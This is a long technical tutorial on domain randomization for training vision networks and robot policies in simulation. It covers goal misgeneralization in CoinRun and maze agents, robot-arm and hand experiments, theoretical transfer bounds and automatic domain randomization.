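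They argue that the varied values don't have to be realistic, so a texture that exists only in the simulator will do as long as texture also varies in the real world. To test this, they trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target while the background color and the table's texture changed at random, then ran the trained policies on a real arm. A policy trained on the varied images alone touched the target in 5 of 10 attempts. Two others, also trained to represent equivalent situations similarly, succeeded in 8 and 7. With ten attempts each, the differences could be due to chance. They didn't test a policy trained without variation on the real arm, so the experiment can't show how much the choice of features mattered.

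### Features that look irrelevant but are not

Color is the feature that most often causes problems. Mozifian and colleagues give the example of a robot that must reach a red goal. Shifting the colors of the finished image may turn the goal green while the simulator still rewards the robot for reaching it, so the image no longer matches the reward. A milder form of the problem occurred with the industrial parts described earlier, when random materials made O-rings harder to tell from washers.

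Sometimes it's unclear from the training data whether color is irrelevant. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. When they then put it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. In training, going to the yellow thing and going to the line had always earned the same reward. A developer therefore has to decide whether the agent should follow color or shape, and vary the other during training.

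A later case study, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test in a simplified maze with more than 1,000 agents and more than 10 million episodes. The agents had learned to detect the goal through one color channel, such as red or green. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and retraining with a different random starting point could change it. So if a developer leaves the ambiguity in place, retraining may produce an agent that behaves differently.

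Passing the criterion doesn't guarantee that varying a feature will help, either. Mozifian and colleagues define a valid intervention as one that improves performance in new settings, and conclude that every change that leaves the task equivalent is valid. Two results from earlier sections count against that conclusion. Random colors don't alter the task in a car-racing game, but the policy of Slaoui and colleagues failed to learn at all when every color was allowed. A floating car is still a car, but detectors trained on floating cars missed many small cars. The criterion protects against wrong labels, but finding out whether the variation helps more than it hurts takes an experiment.

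### What happens when a feature never varies

The opposite mistake is to leave something constant because nobody thought of it as a feature. Langosco and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin. They trained the agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The levels differed in almost every way, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

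After training, the agent reached the coin reliably. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin at random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a policy keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This can be worse than incompetence, because a capable agent can do more damage while pursuing a wrong goal.

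To check what the agent had learned instead, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran on through it in all 114 cases, so it had learned to move right, not to head for the wall. The same constant feature had led a second network, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the training, to learn a different wrong rule. Its estimate was highest beside the wall, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to it.

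The raw success rate overstates how well the agent learned to seek the coin. In a replication described in *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, since an agent moving right often runs into the coin by accident. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the difference.

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, placing the coin at random in a larger share of the training levels for each one. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the levels (about 2,000) greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin, and more randomization helped further. Placing the coin at random within a limited area can also be enough. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere in the level.

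A small amount of variation doesn't always suffice. In another maze game, Langosco and colleagues first fixed a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, and the agent learned to seek the location instead of the object, as in CoinRun. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner. The agent improved as the region grew, but it kept using location as a substitute for the cheese until the region was quite large. This is probably because the wrong rule does little harm when the region is small, since an agent that heads for the corner still ends up close to the cheese.

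*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea precise. Suppose the total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the right and wrong goals require different behavior in a share α of the training levels. An agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of 1,000, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 of average reward, which may be too little for training to correct.

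This result shows only what can happen, so it is compatible with the 2% in CoinRun, where training evidently did pick up the difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing levels by regret, the gap between the reward the agent gets in a level and the most it could get there. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so those levels keep coming up until it learns to go to the cheese. In their experiments, existing regret-based algorithms resisted goal misgeneralization better than training on randomly drawn levels, though they sometimes failed too. The approach needs a simulator that can produce the rare levels and a reward that is correct in them, so developers still have to make the coin movable.

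### Five features compared on real robots

*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* provides the most extensive comparison of features on real hardware. The researchers used OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, which is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. It builds on a language model with 7 billion weights. They trained it on five two-armed tasks (pressing a bell, placing a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and picking up two bottles), using 100 simulated demonstrations per task and no real ones.

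They trained a separate version for each choice of randomized features:

- the background, meaning wall and table textures, from a library of 11,000
- the lighting, meaning the color, type, intensity and position of the lights
- distractors on the table, from a set of 731 objects
- the camera position, moved by up to 1 cm
- the table height, moved by up to 3 cm either way

Then they tested the versions in more than 10,000 trials on a real robot. Some trials used a base setting with a white background, the same objects as in training and no distractors. Each of the others changed only the background, the lighting, the objects or the number of distractors. The table gives success rates on the real robot for two of the tasks and the average over all five.

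| Features randomized in training | Pressing a bell | Stacking bowls | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 26.2% | 7.2% |
| Distractors | 3.1% | 27.3% | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.3% | 31.5% | 12.9% |
| Background | 11.5% | 40.4% | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 23.5% | 42.3% | 20.8% |
| Table height | 36.9% | 49.6% | 26.6% |
| Table height, camera and background | 47.7% | 60.0% | 34.2% |
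| All five | 49.7% | 63.1% | 37.8% |

The advantage of the spatial features, camera position and table height, is less consistent across tasks than the averages suggest. Camera position beat background by 12 points on the bell task but by only 2 on the bowls task, and success on the hammer task stayed below 12% whatever the researchers varied. In the rows that combine three features, the detailed counts for the bell task are identical to those for the bottle task. This looks like a copying error, so those rows are a little less certain than the rest.

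Varying the camera position and table height slightly during training makes a large difference, even though the real tests were designed to vary backgrounds, lights and objects instead. In the base setting, the version trained without randomization succeeded in 14 of 120 trials over the five tasks, compared with 28 with random backgrounds, 41 with random camera positions and 50 with random table heights. This is probably because nobody can place a real camera and table exactly where the simulator has them, so that mismatch is present in every trial, while only some trials have an unfamiliar background.

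The results with distractors fit this explanation too. Adding distractors to the real scene lowered success more than any other change, but even with them on the table, the policy trained with random distractors succeeded in only 32 of 360 trials, while the policy trained with random table heights succeeded in 55. A policy that reaches to the wrong height fails even if it can ignore distractors.

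A developer can also vary a relevant feature, such as table height, provided the label changes with it. If the table is 3 cm higher, the arm must stop 3 cm higher, and the simulator can produce a new demonstration with the right movements for each height. If the height never changes in training, a policy can work out how far to reach from an object's position in the image alone, as the detectors of Tobin and colleagues did on their fixed table. Varying the height makes it use other evidence, such as the edges of the table.

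### Redrawing per episode or per frame

A robot's demonstration is a sequence of images, so the developer can randomize a feature either once for the whole episode or again for every frame. The same study compared the two options. It randomized only the background, lighting and camera position per frame, because moving the table or the clutter during a movement would have made the planned motion wrong.

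Redrawing every frame worked as well as or better than keeping the scene fixed throughout an episode in every comparison. Averaged over the five tasks, success on the real robot rose from 15.4% to 21.0% for the background, from 20.8% to 26.7% for the camera and from 12.9% to 13.7% for the lighting. The researchers' explanation is that the policy tends to rely on a scene that stays the same throughout an episode, while constant change makes it focus on the objects that matter.

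Part of the gain may come from showing the policy more backgrounds. With 100 demonstrations per task, drawing once per episode gives the policy at most 100 backgrounds, far fewer than the 1,000 or so sets of textures and lights that the tabletop detectors needed. Redrawing every frame gives it thousands, because each demonstration lasts between about 85 and 313 steps. If this is the main reason for the gain, a developer who can easily generate thousands of episodes would benefit less from redrawing every frame.

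Drawing new values for each frame also suits this model because it chooses its actions from one image at a time. If a policy compared successive images, the walls and lamps would flicker between them in a way that never happens in a real room, and the policy might lose information it needs, such as how far an object has moved relative to its surroundings. Drawing once per episode is the safer starting point for such a policy.

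### Why another study ranks the features differently

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLK*, found nearly the reverse ranking. They trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to walk to objects and to carry boxes by following written instructions. The training images came from rooms that they had scanned with a phone and rebuilt by Gaussian splatting, a technique that represents a scene as a large number of small, soft-edged colored blobs and can render it almost photographically from any angle. They then compared four versions of the policy on walking:

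| Features randomized in training | Walking success |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Camera | 48% |
| Lighting | 87% |
| Both | 90% |

Lighting accounts for nearly all of the gain here, whereas in the robot-arm study camera position helped much more than lighting. The difference probably comes mainly from the tests, because randomizing a feature can only improve a score to the extent that the feature varies in the test. Wang and colleagues present their figures as evidence about transfer to the real robot, but they measured them in simulation with lighting and camera deliberately disturbed, so every trial could involve unfamiliar light. The robot-arm study changed the lighting in only one of its five real test settings, and found that this lowered success less than any other change.

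The tasks also differ in how much precision they need. A walk counts as a success if the robot stops within half a meter of its target without hitting anything, so a 2 cm error in camera position hardly matters. The same error can make an arm miss the top of a bell. A walking robot also carries its camera on its head, so the training images already show each room from many positions, even without camera randomization.

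The way the images are made probably adds to the effect. In *GS-Playground*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that Gaussian splatting, which they use in their own simulator, bakes the lighting of the original scene into the reconstruction. Without lighting randomization, each room therefore has only the light it had when it was scanned.

The ranking of features by importance can change even within a single research group and a single task. Tremblay and colleagues found that lighting mattered most for their car detectors. When the same group placed its cars on streets, Prakash and colleagues found that context, color saturation and contrast mattered more. Developers can use published rankings to find features to try, but not to predict which will matter for a different camera, task and room.

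### Whether variation should respect context

Unrealistic arrangements can hurt performance even if unrealistic textures don't. In the car experiments, placing the cars at random within a street, rather than in unrealistic arrangements, more than doubled the AP on the hard cars. Tremblay and colleagues had already listed scene structure, such as parked cars, among the things to try next.

Prakash and colleagues write the structure as a chain of random draws. Let s be the scenario (say, a rural road with two lanes), g the properties of the whole scene, such as the curve of the road and the position of the sun, c a strip of the scene, such as a lane or a sidewalk, and o an object. The probability of a scene is then

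p(s) · p(g given s) · p(each c given g) · p(each o given its c)

and the renderer turns the result into an image. Plain randomization draws each object without regard to c. In the structured version, the strip determines which kinds of object can appear on it, and everything else stays random. Within a lane, the program puts one car at a random distance from the camera and adds others at least a minimum distance away, until it reaches a limit that is itself random.

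They then removed one component at a time. Replacing the streets and trees with random flat photographs lowered the score considerably, which confirms that the detector was using context. Removing the random changes in color saturation lowered it most, so visual variety was still needed even with structured scenes. Mixing rural, suburban and urban scenes also helped, giving an AP of 52.5, compared with 46.0 for rural scenes alone, 47.7 for suburban and 51.9 for urban. Keeping every car in a lane made the detector worse at finding parked cars and cars on side streets.

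These results are consistent with Mozifian and colleagues' claim that variation need not be realistic. An odd texture changes a feature that carries no information about the answer, whereas a car in the sky breaks a correlation that also holds on real roads. A developer should break the correlations that will fail where the network is used and keep the rest.

If the training images keep the link between objects and their surroundings, the network will rely on it. A detector that has only seen cars on roads may miss one that has rolled down an embankment, just as the cow classifier fails on a beach. Where such cases matter, a reasonable compromise is to place most objects plausibly and a minority anywhere. In the worked example with two cues, randomizing half the images recovered most of the accuracy lost on unrelated backgrounds, with little downside. Prakash and colleagues did not try such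 a mixture.

An experiment by Jia and colleagues shows that mild image adjustments can't make up for a large difference in appearance between simulated and real scenes. They trained the same block-grasping policy in four simulators, with the same randomization in each, and tested it on a real arm. The policy trained in their photorealistic simulator, on a reconstruction of the real workplace, succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, while the other three policies each failed all 20. The randomization varied only the camera's pose and the brightness, contrast and exposure of the finished image. It never varied the textures and backgrounds, where the ordinary simulators looked least like the real scene, so the experiment leaves open whether random textures would have made up for the difference.

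### A procedure for choosing features

These experiments suggest an order of work.

1. **List what could differ.** Compare a few dozen training images with pictures from the place of use, and write down every difference, including small errors in the position of the camera. Then look for what all the training images have in common, because constants are easy to overlook. They can be quite abstract. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in levels that always had twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful instead, the agent went on collecting keys it had no use for.

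2. **Apply the criterion to each feature.** Imagine changing only that feature and ask whether the correct answer changes. If it doesn't, the feature can vary freely. If it does, but the simulator can compute the new answer, the feature can vary together with its label, as table height did. If it does and nothing can correct the label, leave the feature alone. Check color and size with particular care whenever the network has to tell similar objects apart.

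3. **Look for links worth keeping.** For each feature that passed, ask whether it predicts the answer where the network will be used. If it does so reliably, and the object alone may not give enough evidence, draw the feature at random within the plausible arrangements.

4. **Decide how often to redraw.** Aim for at least a thousand different combinations of textures and lights. For video or robot demonstrations, redraw visual features every frame if the network sees one frame at a time. Draw anything that affects the planned movement once per episode.

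5. **Test the features separately and together.** Train one version with nothing varied, one with everything varied, and one for each feature left out of the full set. Leaving features out is more informative than adding them singly, because a feature may only help once another problem is out of the way. If training that many versions costs too much, group the features into spatial and visual ones, as the robot-arm study did.

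6. **Test on real images, and change one thing at a time there too.** A score on a mixed test set depends on which changes happen to be common in it. Add a baseline that ignores the object altogether, like the invisible coin that Langosco and colleagues used to estimate how often an agent would hit the coin by accident. Repeat the training a few times where possible, since ten or twenty trials can't separate success rates of 50% and 70%.

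The developer chooses the size of each range. The robot-arm study used 1 cm for the camera and Wang and colleagues used 2 cm, but neither compared several values. An algorithm can also set the ranges during training by widening each one as the network improves.

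## Training a robot hand on varied appearance and varied physics

Unlike the features discussed so far, friction changes how hard a finger should press and isn't visible in an image, so a robot has to handle the object to find out how much there is.

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI varied both appearance and physics in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). They trained a five-fingered robot hand, the Shadow Dexterous Hand, entirely in simulation to turn a block in its palm. In each trial, the hand has to turn the block to within 0.4 radians (23 degrees) of a target orientation, and then a new target appears. The trial ends when the hand drops the block, spends 80 seconds on one target without reaching it, or reaches 50 targets. The score is the number of targets reached in a row.

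### Two networks trained separately

The first network estimates the block's pose (its position and orientation) from three cameras that view the hand from different sides. Like the 2017 tabletop detector, it learns from rendered images with exact labels. To get realistic poses, the team ran a trained policy in the simulator to collect a million states, then rendered them with a new random appearance for each training batch.

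The second network is the policy that moves the fingers, and it takes no images as input. About 12 times a second, it receives the block's position, the rotation still needed, and the positions of the five fingertips, which a motion-capture system measures with markers. It outputs a change of angle for each of 20 joints, chosen from 11 possible values per joint. The team trained it by reinforcement learning. At each step, the reward is how far the block has turned toward the target, plus 5 points for reaching the target and minus 20 for dropping the block.

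The policy is an LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next. The hand has touch sensors, but the team didn't use them, because the readings depend on things like air pressure and temperature that would have been hard to simulate.

Because of this division, varying colors and lights affects only the vision network's training, and varying friction and mass affects only the policy's. These are some of the ranges of variation.

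| Property | Range in training | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Color of the robot | any color | vision |
| Hue of the block's faces | within 1% of the measured value | vision |
| Lights | 4 to 6, anywhere above the hand | vision |
| Image contrast | 50% to 150% | vision |
| Camera position | within 1.5 mm of the measured value | vision |
| Surface friction | 70% to 130% of the calibrated value | policy |
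| Masses of the block and the hand's parts | 50% to 150% | policy |
| Damping of the joints | 30% to 300% | policy |
| Size of the block | 95% to 105% | policy |

The hue of the block barely varies, while the robot can be any color. This is probably because the colors of the block's faces help to show which way it is turned, whereas the robot's hue is irrelevant.

The team also added effects that the simulator leaves out, such as slack in the tendons and small random pushes on the block. Each motor had a 50% chance of responding 80 milliseconds late for a whole episode. The team centered many of the physics ranges on measurements. They recorded a few minutes of finger movements on the real hand and adjusted 264 simulator values until the simulated hand moved the same way. They found it important to center each range on a physically reasonable value, though they also needed a lot of variation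 around it.

### Ignoring appearance, adapting to physics

The vision network can ignore the color of the robot for the same reason that the cow classifier can ignore the background.

Friction and mass do change the right action. To hold a block between two fingertips, each finger must press with a force of at least the block's weight divided by twice the friction coefficient. Within the ranges above, the force needed varies from about 0.4 times the normal value for a light block with high friction to 2.1 times for a heavy block with low friction. A policy could always press hard enough for the worst case, but that would probably make the block harder to turn.

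The difference can be written in the notation used earlier. Let x be the situation the policy observes, let e be the hidden property, and let a(x, e) be the best action. Suppose a policy that sees only x pays the squared distance between its action and the best one. It does best by choosing the average of a(x, e) over all values of e, and it then pays the variance of a(x, e). If e is a color, the best action is the same for every e, so the variance is zero and the policy loses nothing by ignoring e. If e is friction, the policy keeps paying unless it gets information about e. The history h of the episode provides some, and lowers the average cost from

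E[ Var(a given x) ] to E[ Var(a given x and h) ]

Sometimes no compromise works at all. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a minimal example. A system has a position x that should stay near zero, and the controller adds a push u at each step:

next x = a·x + u, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1

Without a push, the size of x grows by 10% per step, and x also changes sign each step if a is −1.1. If the push is a fixed multiple of the position, u = k·x, then x shrinks toward zero only when a + k is between −1 and 1. This requires k to be between −2.1 and −0.1 for a = 1.1, and between 0.1 and 2.1 for a = −1.1, so no single k works for both.

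A controller that remembers one step can stabilize both systems by setting u to −0.21 times the previous position. If the previous position had the same sign as the current one, a is probably 1.1 and the push should go against the current position. If the sign has just flipped, a is probably −1.1 and the push should go in the direction of the current position. Pushing against the previous position is correct in both cases, and x shrinks by about 15% per step in the long run.

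Memory helps in this way only if the hidden property stays the same for a while, so Andrychowicz and colleagues randomized friction, mass and the other physical properties once per episode. The policy could not predict when the block would be randomly pushed, so it could only learn to recover from the pushes.

The team found signs that the policy inferred the physics. After the policy had handled a simulated block for 5 seconds, its memory could be used to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average with 80% accuracy, though this doesn't show that the policy used that information. In a simulator without variation, a policy without memory learned the task as quickly and as well as one with memory. With full variation, the policy with memory did better, and on the real hand it reached a median of 13 targets, compared with 3.5 for a policy without memory. The team tested these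 two policies on different dates, and repairs in between may have changed the hand, but the gap is large.

### How accurate the vision network was

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the vision network on images from the renderer used in training, on images from a different renderer, and on 992 sets of real images.

| Test images | Error in orientation | Error in position |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer used in training | 2.7° | 3.1 mm |
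| Unfamiliar renderer | 3.2° | 3.7 mm |
| Real cameras | 5.0° | 9.3 mm |

The second renderer made little difference, but on real images the position error was three times as large. Some of that increase is measurement error, because badly placed or hidden markers caused errors in the motion-capture system that supplied the true poses. An orientation error of 5 degrees is small when the orientation only has to be within 23 degrees of the target.

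The team still found it helped to put a white background behind the hand, and to wipe the block between trials to remove dirt that came off the hand. Neither step would have helped a network that fully ignored irrelevant features. The published ranges don't include the background, so the network may never have been trained on a cluttered one.

### How much the variation helped the policy

To see which kinds of variation mattered, the team trained policies with some kinds left out and ran each policy ten times on the real hand. In the table, "unmodeled effects" are mainly the delays, the slack and the random pushes, and "sensor noise" is random error added to the measured positions.

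| Variation in training | Source of the block's pose | Median targets | Mean targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | motion capture | 13 | 18.8 |
| All but sensor noise | motion capture | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| All but physics | motion capture | 2 | 3.5 |
| All but unmodeled effects | motion capture | 2 | 3.5 |
| None | motion capture | 0 | 1.1 |
| All | cameras | 11.5 | 15.2 |
| All but sensor noise | cameras | 3.5 | 5.9 |

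Scores for a single policy varied widely between trials. The policy trained with all variation reached 50 targets in one trial and only 1 in another, so its lead over the policy trained without sensor noise could be chance. Its lead over the policy trained without varied physics is much less likely to be chance, because six of its ten trials beat the other policy's best. Training with sensor noise mattered more when the pose came from cameras, as one would expect, because the vision network makes larger errors than motion capture.

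Variation made training much slower. Without it, the policy needed about 3 years of simulated practice, which took 1.5 hours on a cluster of 384 machines. With full variation, it needed about 100 years, or 50 hours on the same cluster, to do as well in the simulator. The reality gap also remained wide, with the same policy reaching a median of 50 targets in simulation and 13 on the real hand. A separately trained policy for an eight-sided prism reached a median of 5, and with a ball the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. The team suggests this may be because they had not varied any properties that govern rolling.

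### Nobody removed the appearance variation alone

None of these experiments, including those in the appendices, compares the vision network with one trained on a fixed appearance. The policies in the first five rows got the block's pose from motion capture, so the one trained with "no variation" did not use images. The last two rows differ only in sensor noise.

The fall from 13 targets to 0 is therefore evidence for varying physics, delays and noise, not for varying colors and lights. The 5-degree error shows that a network trained on varied renderings can work on real images, but not how much the variation helped. More direct evidence on appearance comes from other experiments, such as the comparison of fixed and varied hallways for the drone. OpenAI also tested this in its later Rubik's cube system, where the vision network misjudged the cube's orientation in real images by about 8 degrees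 when trained with variation and by 129 degrees when trained without it.

### When training on many simulators is guaranteed to work

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, worked out conditions under which a policy trained on varied physics is guaranteed to do well in the real world. They treat each setting of the simulator as a Markov decision process, with a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The settings differ only in these probabilities, because friction and mass affect what happens next. Chen and colleagues assume that one setting matches the real world exactly, but that nobody knows which one.

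At the start of each episode, training picks one of M settings at random and keeps it for all H steps. The result, they assume, is the policy with the highest average reward over all the settings. They then bound the sim-to-real gap, which is the difference between the total reward of the best policy for the real world and the total reward that the trained policy gets there:

Gap = V(best policy for the real world) − V(trained policy)

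If each step earns at most 1, the gap is at most H.

Chen and colleagues bound the trained policy's gap without knowing what the policy does. If some policy has a gap of at most C in every setting, its gaps over all M settings add up to at most M·C. The trained policy has the highest average reward, so its gaps can't add up to more than that. No gap is negative, so its gap in any one setting, including the real world, is also at most M·C. A natural way to design a policy with a small gap in every setting is to try informative actions first, rule out the settings that don't fit what happens, and then act as well as possible in the ones that are left.

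How small the gap is depends on the settings:

- Mistakes must be reversible. From any state, some policy must be able to reach any other within D steps on average. Without this condition, the gap can grow in proportion to H.
- If any two settings differ clearly in at least one situation, the policy can identify the right one quickly, and the gap grows only with the cube of the logarithm of H.
- If some settings are nearly alike, the gap is at most of the order of D·√(M³·H·log(MH)). It grows with the square root of H, so the loss per step shrinks toward zero in long episodes. Chen and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no policy can avoid a gap that grows with √H.
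- If there are infinitely many settings, as with a continuous range of friction, the policy must do about equally well in settings close to the real one. The main term of the bound is then divided by the probability of drawing a setting that close.

The designed policy needs memory to compare what has happened so far with what would be expected under each setting. Without memory, a policy's loss per step in the worst case doesn't shrink as the episode gets longer. In Fujinami and colleagues' example, too, a controller without memory fails forever in at least one of the two systems.

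Under the last condition, overly wide ranges appear to increase the loss. If a developer doubles the range of each of ten properties, a random draw is about 1,000 times less likely to land near the real world, and the main term of the bound grows by the same factor. The bound is only an upper limit, so the actual loss may be far smaller.

The theorems only loosely describe the robot hand. A hand that has dropped the block can't pick it up again, which violates the theorems' first condition. The bounds are also too large to be useful for a single trial. With ten settings and D = 10, and ignoring the constant factor, the √H bound only falls below the trivial limit of H after about 1.7 million steps, or nearly 40 hours of continuous movement. The result is more useful as an explanation of why memory helps than as a prediction of how well a given robot will do.

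Two later papers describe further limits. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known bounds of this kind require a finite set of actions, while most robots choose from a continuous range. The hand of Andrychowicz and colleagues meets this requirement because it picks one of 11 values per joint. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which the trained policy breaks a safety limit even though every simulator is arbitrarily close to the real world. This happens because the risky action earns the most reward on average and is slightly less dangerous in simulation than in reality.

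### A cheaper hand without markers

Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022), in *DeXtreme*, repeated the block task at NVIDIA with a four-fingered Allegro Hand, which costs about a tenth as much as the Shadow Hand. They worked in an open laboratory with three ordinary cameras, without the markers or surrounding cage used in 2018. Sensors in the joints replaced motion capture of the fingertips.

This made the system depend more on the vision network. The network learned from 5 million rendered images, with simulated cameras placed anywhere in a zone 30 cm thick around the hand, whereas the 2018 cameras had moved by 1.5 mm at most. The team also replaced backgrounds at random, blurred images as if the cube were moving, and pasted parts of one image into another. The network finds the cube's eight corners in each image, and ordinary geometry turns them into a pose. The cameras therefore don't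 have to be in one fixed arrangement, and the network also worked on scenes unrelated to the Allegro Hand.

Color was unreliable here too, because the network confused the faces when the lighting changed. A yellow face could look white from some angles. The team put letters on the colored faces, which gave the network a cue that stays the same when the lighting changes.

Handa and colleagues also prepared the policy for mistakes by the vision network. In up to 30% of the steps of a simulated episode, they replaced the cube pose given to the policy with a random one, so that a single bad estimate would not corrupt the policy's memory. They also varied friction, mass, stiffness and delays. The policy trained for 42 simulated years on eight graphics processors. At 2022 cloud prices, they estimated the cost at $554, compared with $14,280 for the 2018 policy.

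With ranges set manually, the policy averaged 10.0, 11.9 and 14.8 targets on three days, so the cheaper setup came close to the 15.2 that the 2018 hand had reached with cameras. Its task was also harder, because the targets could be in any orientation, not only those with a face pointing upward. When an algorithm widened the ranges during training, the average on the best day was 27.8 targets and the longest run was 112. The 2018 trials stopped at 50 targets, and with the same cap the new policy's best average would be 23.1.

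Performance on the real hand still fell short of simulation, where the policy with hand-set ranges averaged about 35 targets. Two policies trained with the same ranges but different random starting points could perform very differently on the real hand, so a good score in simulation was not enough to tell which would transfer. Handa and colleagues suspect that many policies perform alike in simulation but differently outside it. The hand also had physical limits that the variation did not cover. Sticky tape left on the palm from another project stopped the cube from sliding, and the team had to remove it.

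### Robot hands in 2025 and 2026

In the 2018 version, the policy had to learn by itself to infer the physics. Many newer systems train for this directly, in two stages. First, a teacher policy learns in simulation with access to the true friction, mass and pose. Then a student policy, which receives only what the real robot can sense, learns to reproduce the teacher's actions. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 methods for multi-fingered hands and found that 54 rely on reinforcement learning in simulation with such hidden information, and that 23 have the second stage. In one system, Hora, the student estimates a summary of nine hidden object properties from the last 30 joint readings.

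*Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design* (2026) varies size, mass, friction and the strength of the controllers partly so that the student has something to infer. If friction never changed, the student could learn the right movements for that one value and would not need to use signs of slipping.

Some of these hands work without a camera, so appearance doesn't affect them. *Learning Robust Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation from Joint Sensors with Proprioceptive Transformer* (2026) describes a hand that spins a 5.5 cm cube using only its joint sensors. This is easier than the 2018 task in one respect, because the cube only has to keep turning about a vertical axis, not reach a particular orientation. Training for hands that use cameras still varies the images. *DexMani* (2026) randomizes the object's color, the lighting and the camera position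 once per episode, and the brightness and contrast every frame.

Researchers also measure more before they vary anything. For *WM-Craftnet* (2026), the team moved each joint of the real hand back and forth and tuned the simulator until its joints followed the real ones to within 0.2 degrees on average. They then used variation to cover the remaining differences. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes a related approach, where a network learns how each joint behaves from data that the real hand collects by itself. But researchers still often vary the object's properties widely. In *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026), the mass ranges from 10 to 100 grams and the friction from half to twice its normal value, while in 2018 the heaviest block weighed only three times as much as the lightest.

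The most useful variation can be in how the motors respond rather than in a physical constant. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) reports that the most effective technique its team tried was freezing the commands to three random joints for up to ten steps at a time. This imitates motors that respond late or miss a command, which the team had seen on the real hand. In the 2018 results, leaving out delays and slack did as much harm as leaving out varied friction and mass.

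Some contacts are still too hard to simulate. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025), Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues trained a hand to turn a screwdriver, simulating the screw as a simple hinge. They varied the physics and used a student policy that inferred hidden properties, but on the real robot the policy made 41.6% of the required turns and never finished the job. The team then used that policy to move the fingers while a person steered the arm, recorded 72 demonstrations with touch readings, and trained a new policy on them, which reached 95%. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026), a different hand on the cube task averaged only 2.0 successes over ten trials, despite careful measurement of the hardware and varied physics. According to Abuelsamen, 22 of the 34 methods published in 2025 learned from human demonstrations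 instead of from simulation.

It can also be hard to tell what a policy trained on. Abuelsamen compared papers with their released code and found one system whose range for joint noise was four times as wide as stated, and another whose code set the random disturbance force described in the paper to zero. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) reports a similar fault in its own training code. The program drew a random friction and mass for the cube, but a later step overwrote both, so every policy trained with one friction value and a cube of 69.2 grams. The paper lists both as not varied. An easy check is to read the values back from the running simulator and record them with the results.

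## Letting an algorithm decide how much to vary

A developer who sets randomization ranges by hand may make them too narrow or too wide. The real value may lie outside a narrow range, where the network has had no training. Too wide a range slows training or makes it fail, as happened in the car-racing game when Slaoui and colleagues allowed every color.

Ranges that once worked can also stop working. After 2018, OpenAI's robotics team rebuilt parts of its robot hand and corrected its simulator. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, report that the 2018 policy, which had turned the block to an average of 18.8 targets in a row, then averaged only 4.0. They also trained a new policy in the corrected simulator with the 2018 ranges, which the team had found through months of trial and error. It averaged 42.5 targets in simulation but 2.7 on the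 real hand.

### How automatic domain randomization works

Automatic domain randomization (ADR) is an algorithm that widens the range of each randomized parameter whenever the network performs well at the edge of that range.

1. Start with a single environment, so that every range has zero width. For the policy, this environment uses values measured on the real robot.
2. Pick one property at random and flip a coin to choose the upper or lower end of its range. Fix the property at that end and draw all the others from their current ranges.
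3. Run the network in this environment and add its score to a list kept for that end.
4. When the list is full, average the scores and empty the list.
5. If the average reaches the upper threshold, move that end outward by a fixed step. If it is at or below the lower threshold, move the end inward by the same step. Otherwise leave it where it is.

Between these tests, the network trains on environments drawn from all the current ranges. ADR only supplies training data, so it works with reinforcement learning and with ordinary training on labeled images.

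For the policy, the score was the number of targets reached in a row, with thresholds of 20 and 10. Each list held 240 scores and the step was 0.02. Half of all episodes were edge tests, though the policy trained on those too. For the vision network, the score was the share of images on which all its estimates were within 5 degrees for angles and 5 mm for position. The thresholds were 70% and 30%.

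Akkaya and colleagues measure the total amount of variation by its entropy, which for independent, evenly drawn properties is

entropy = (1/d) · Σ log(highᵢ − lowᵢ)

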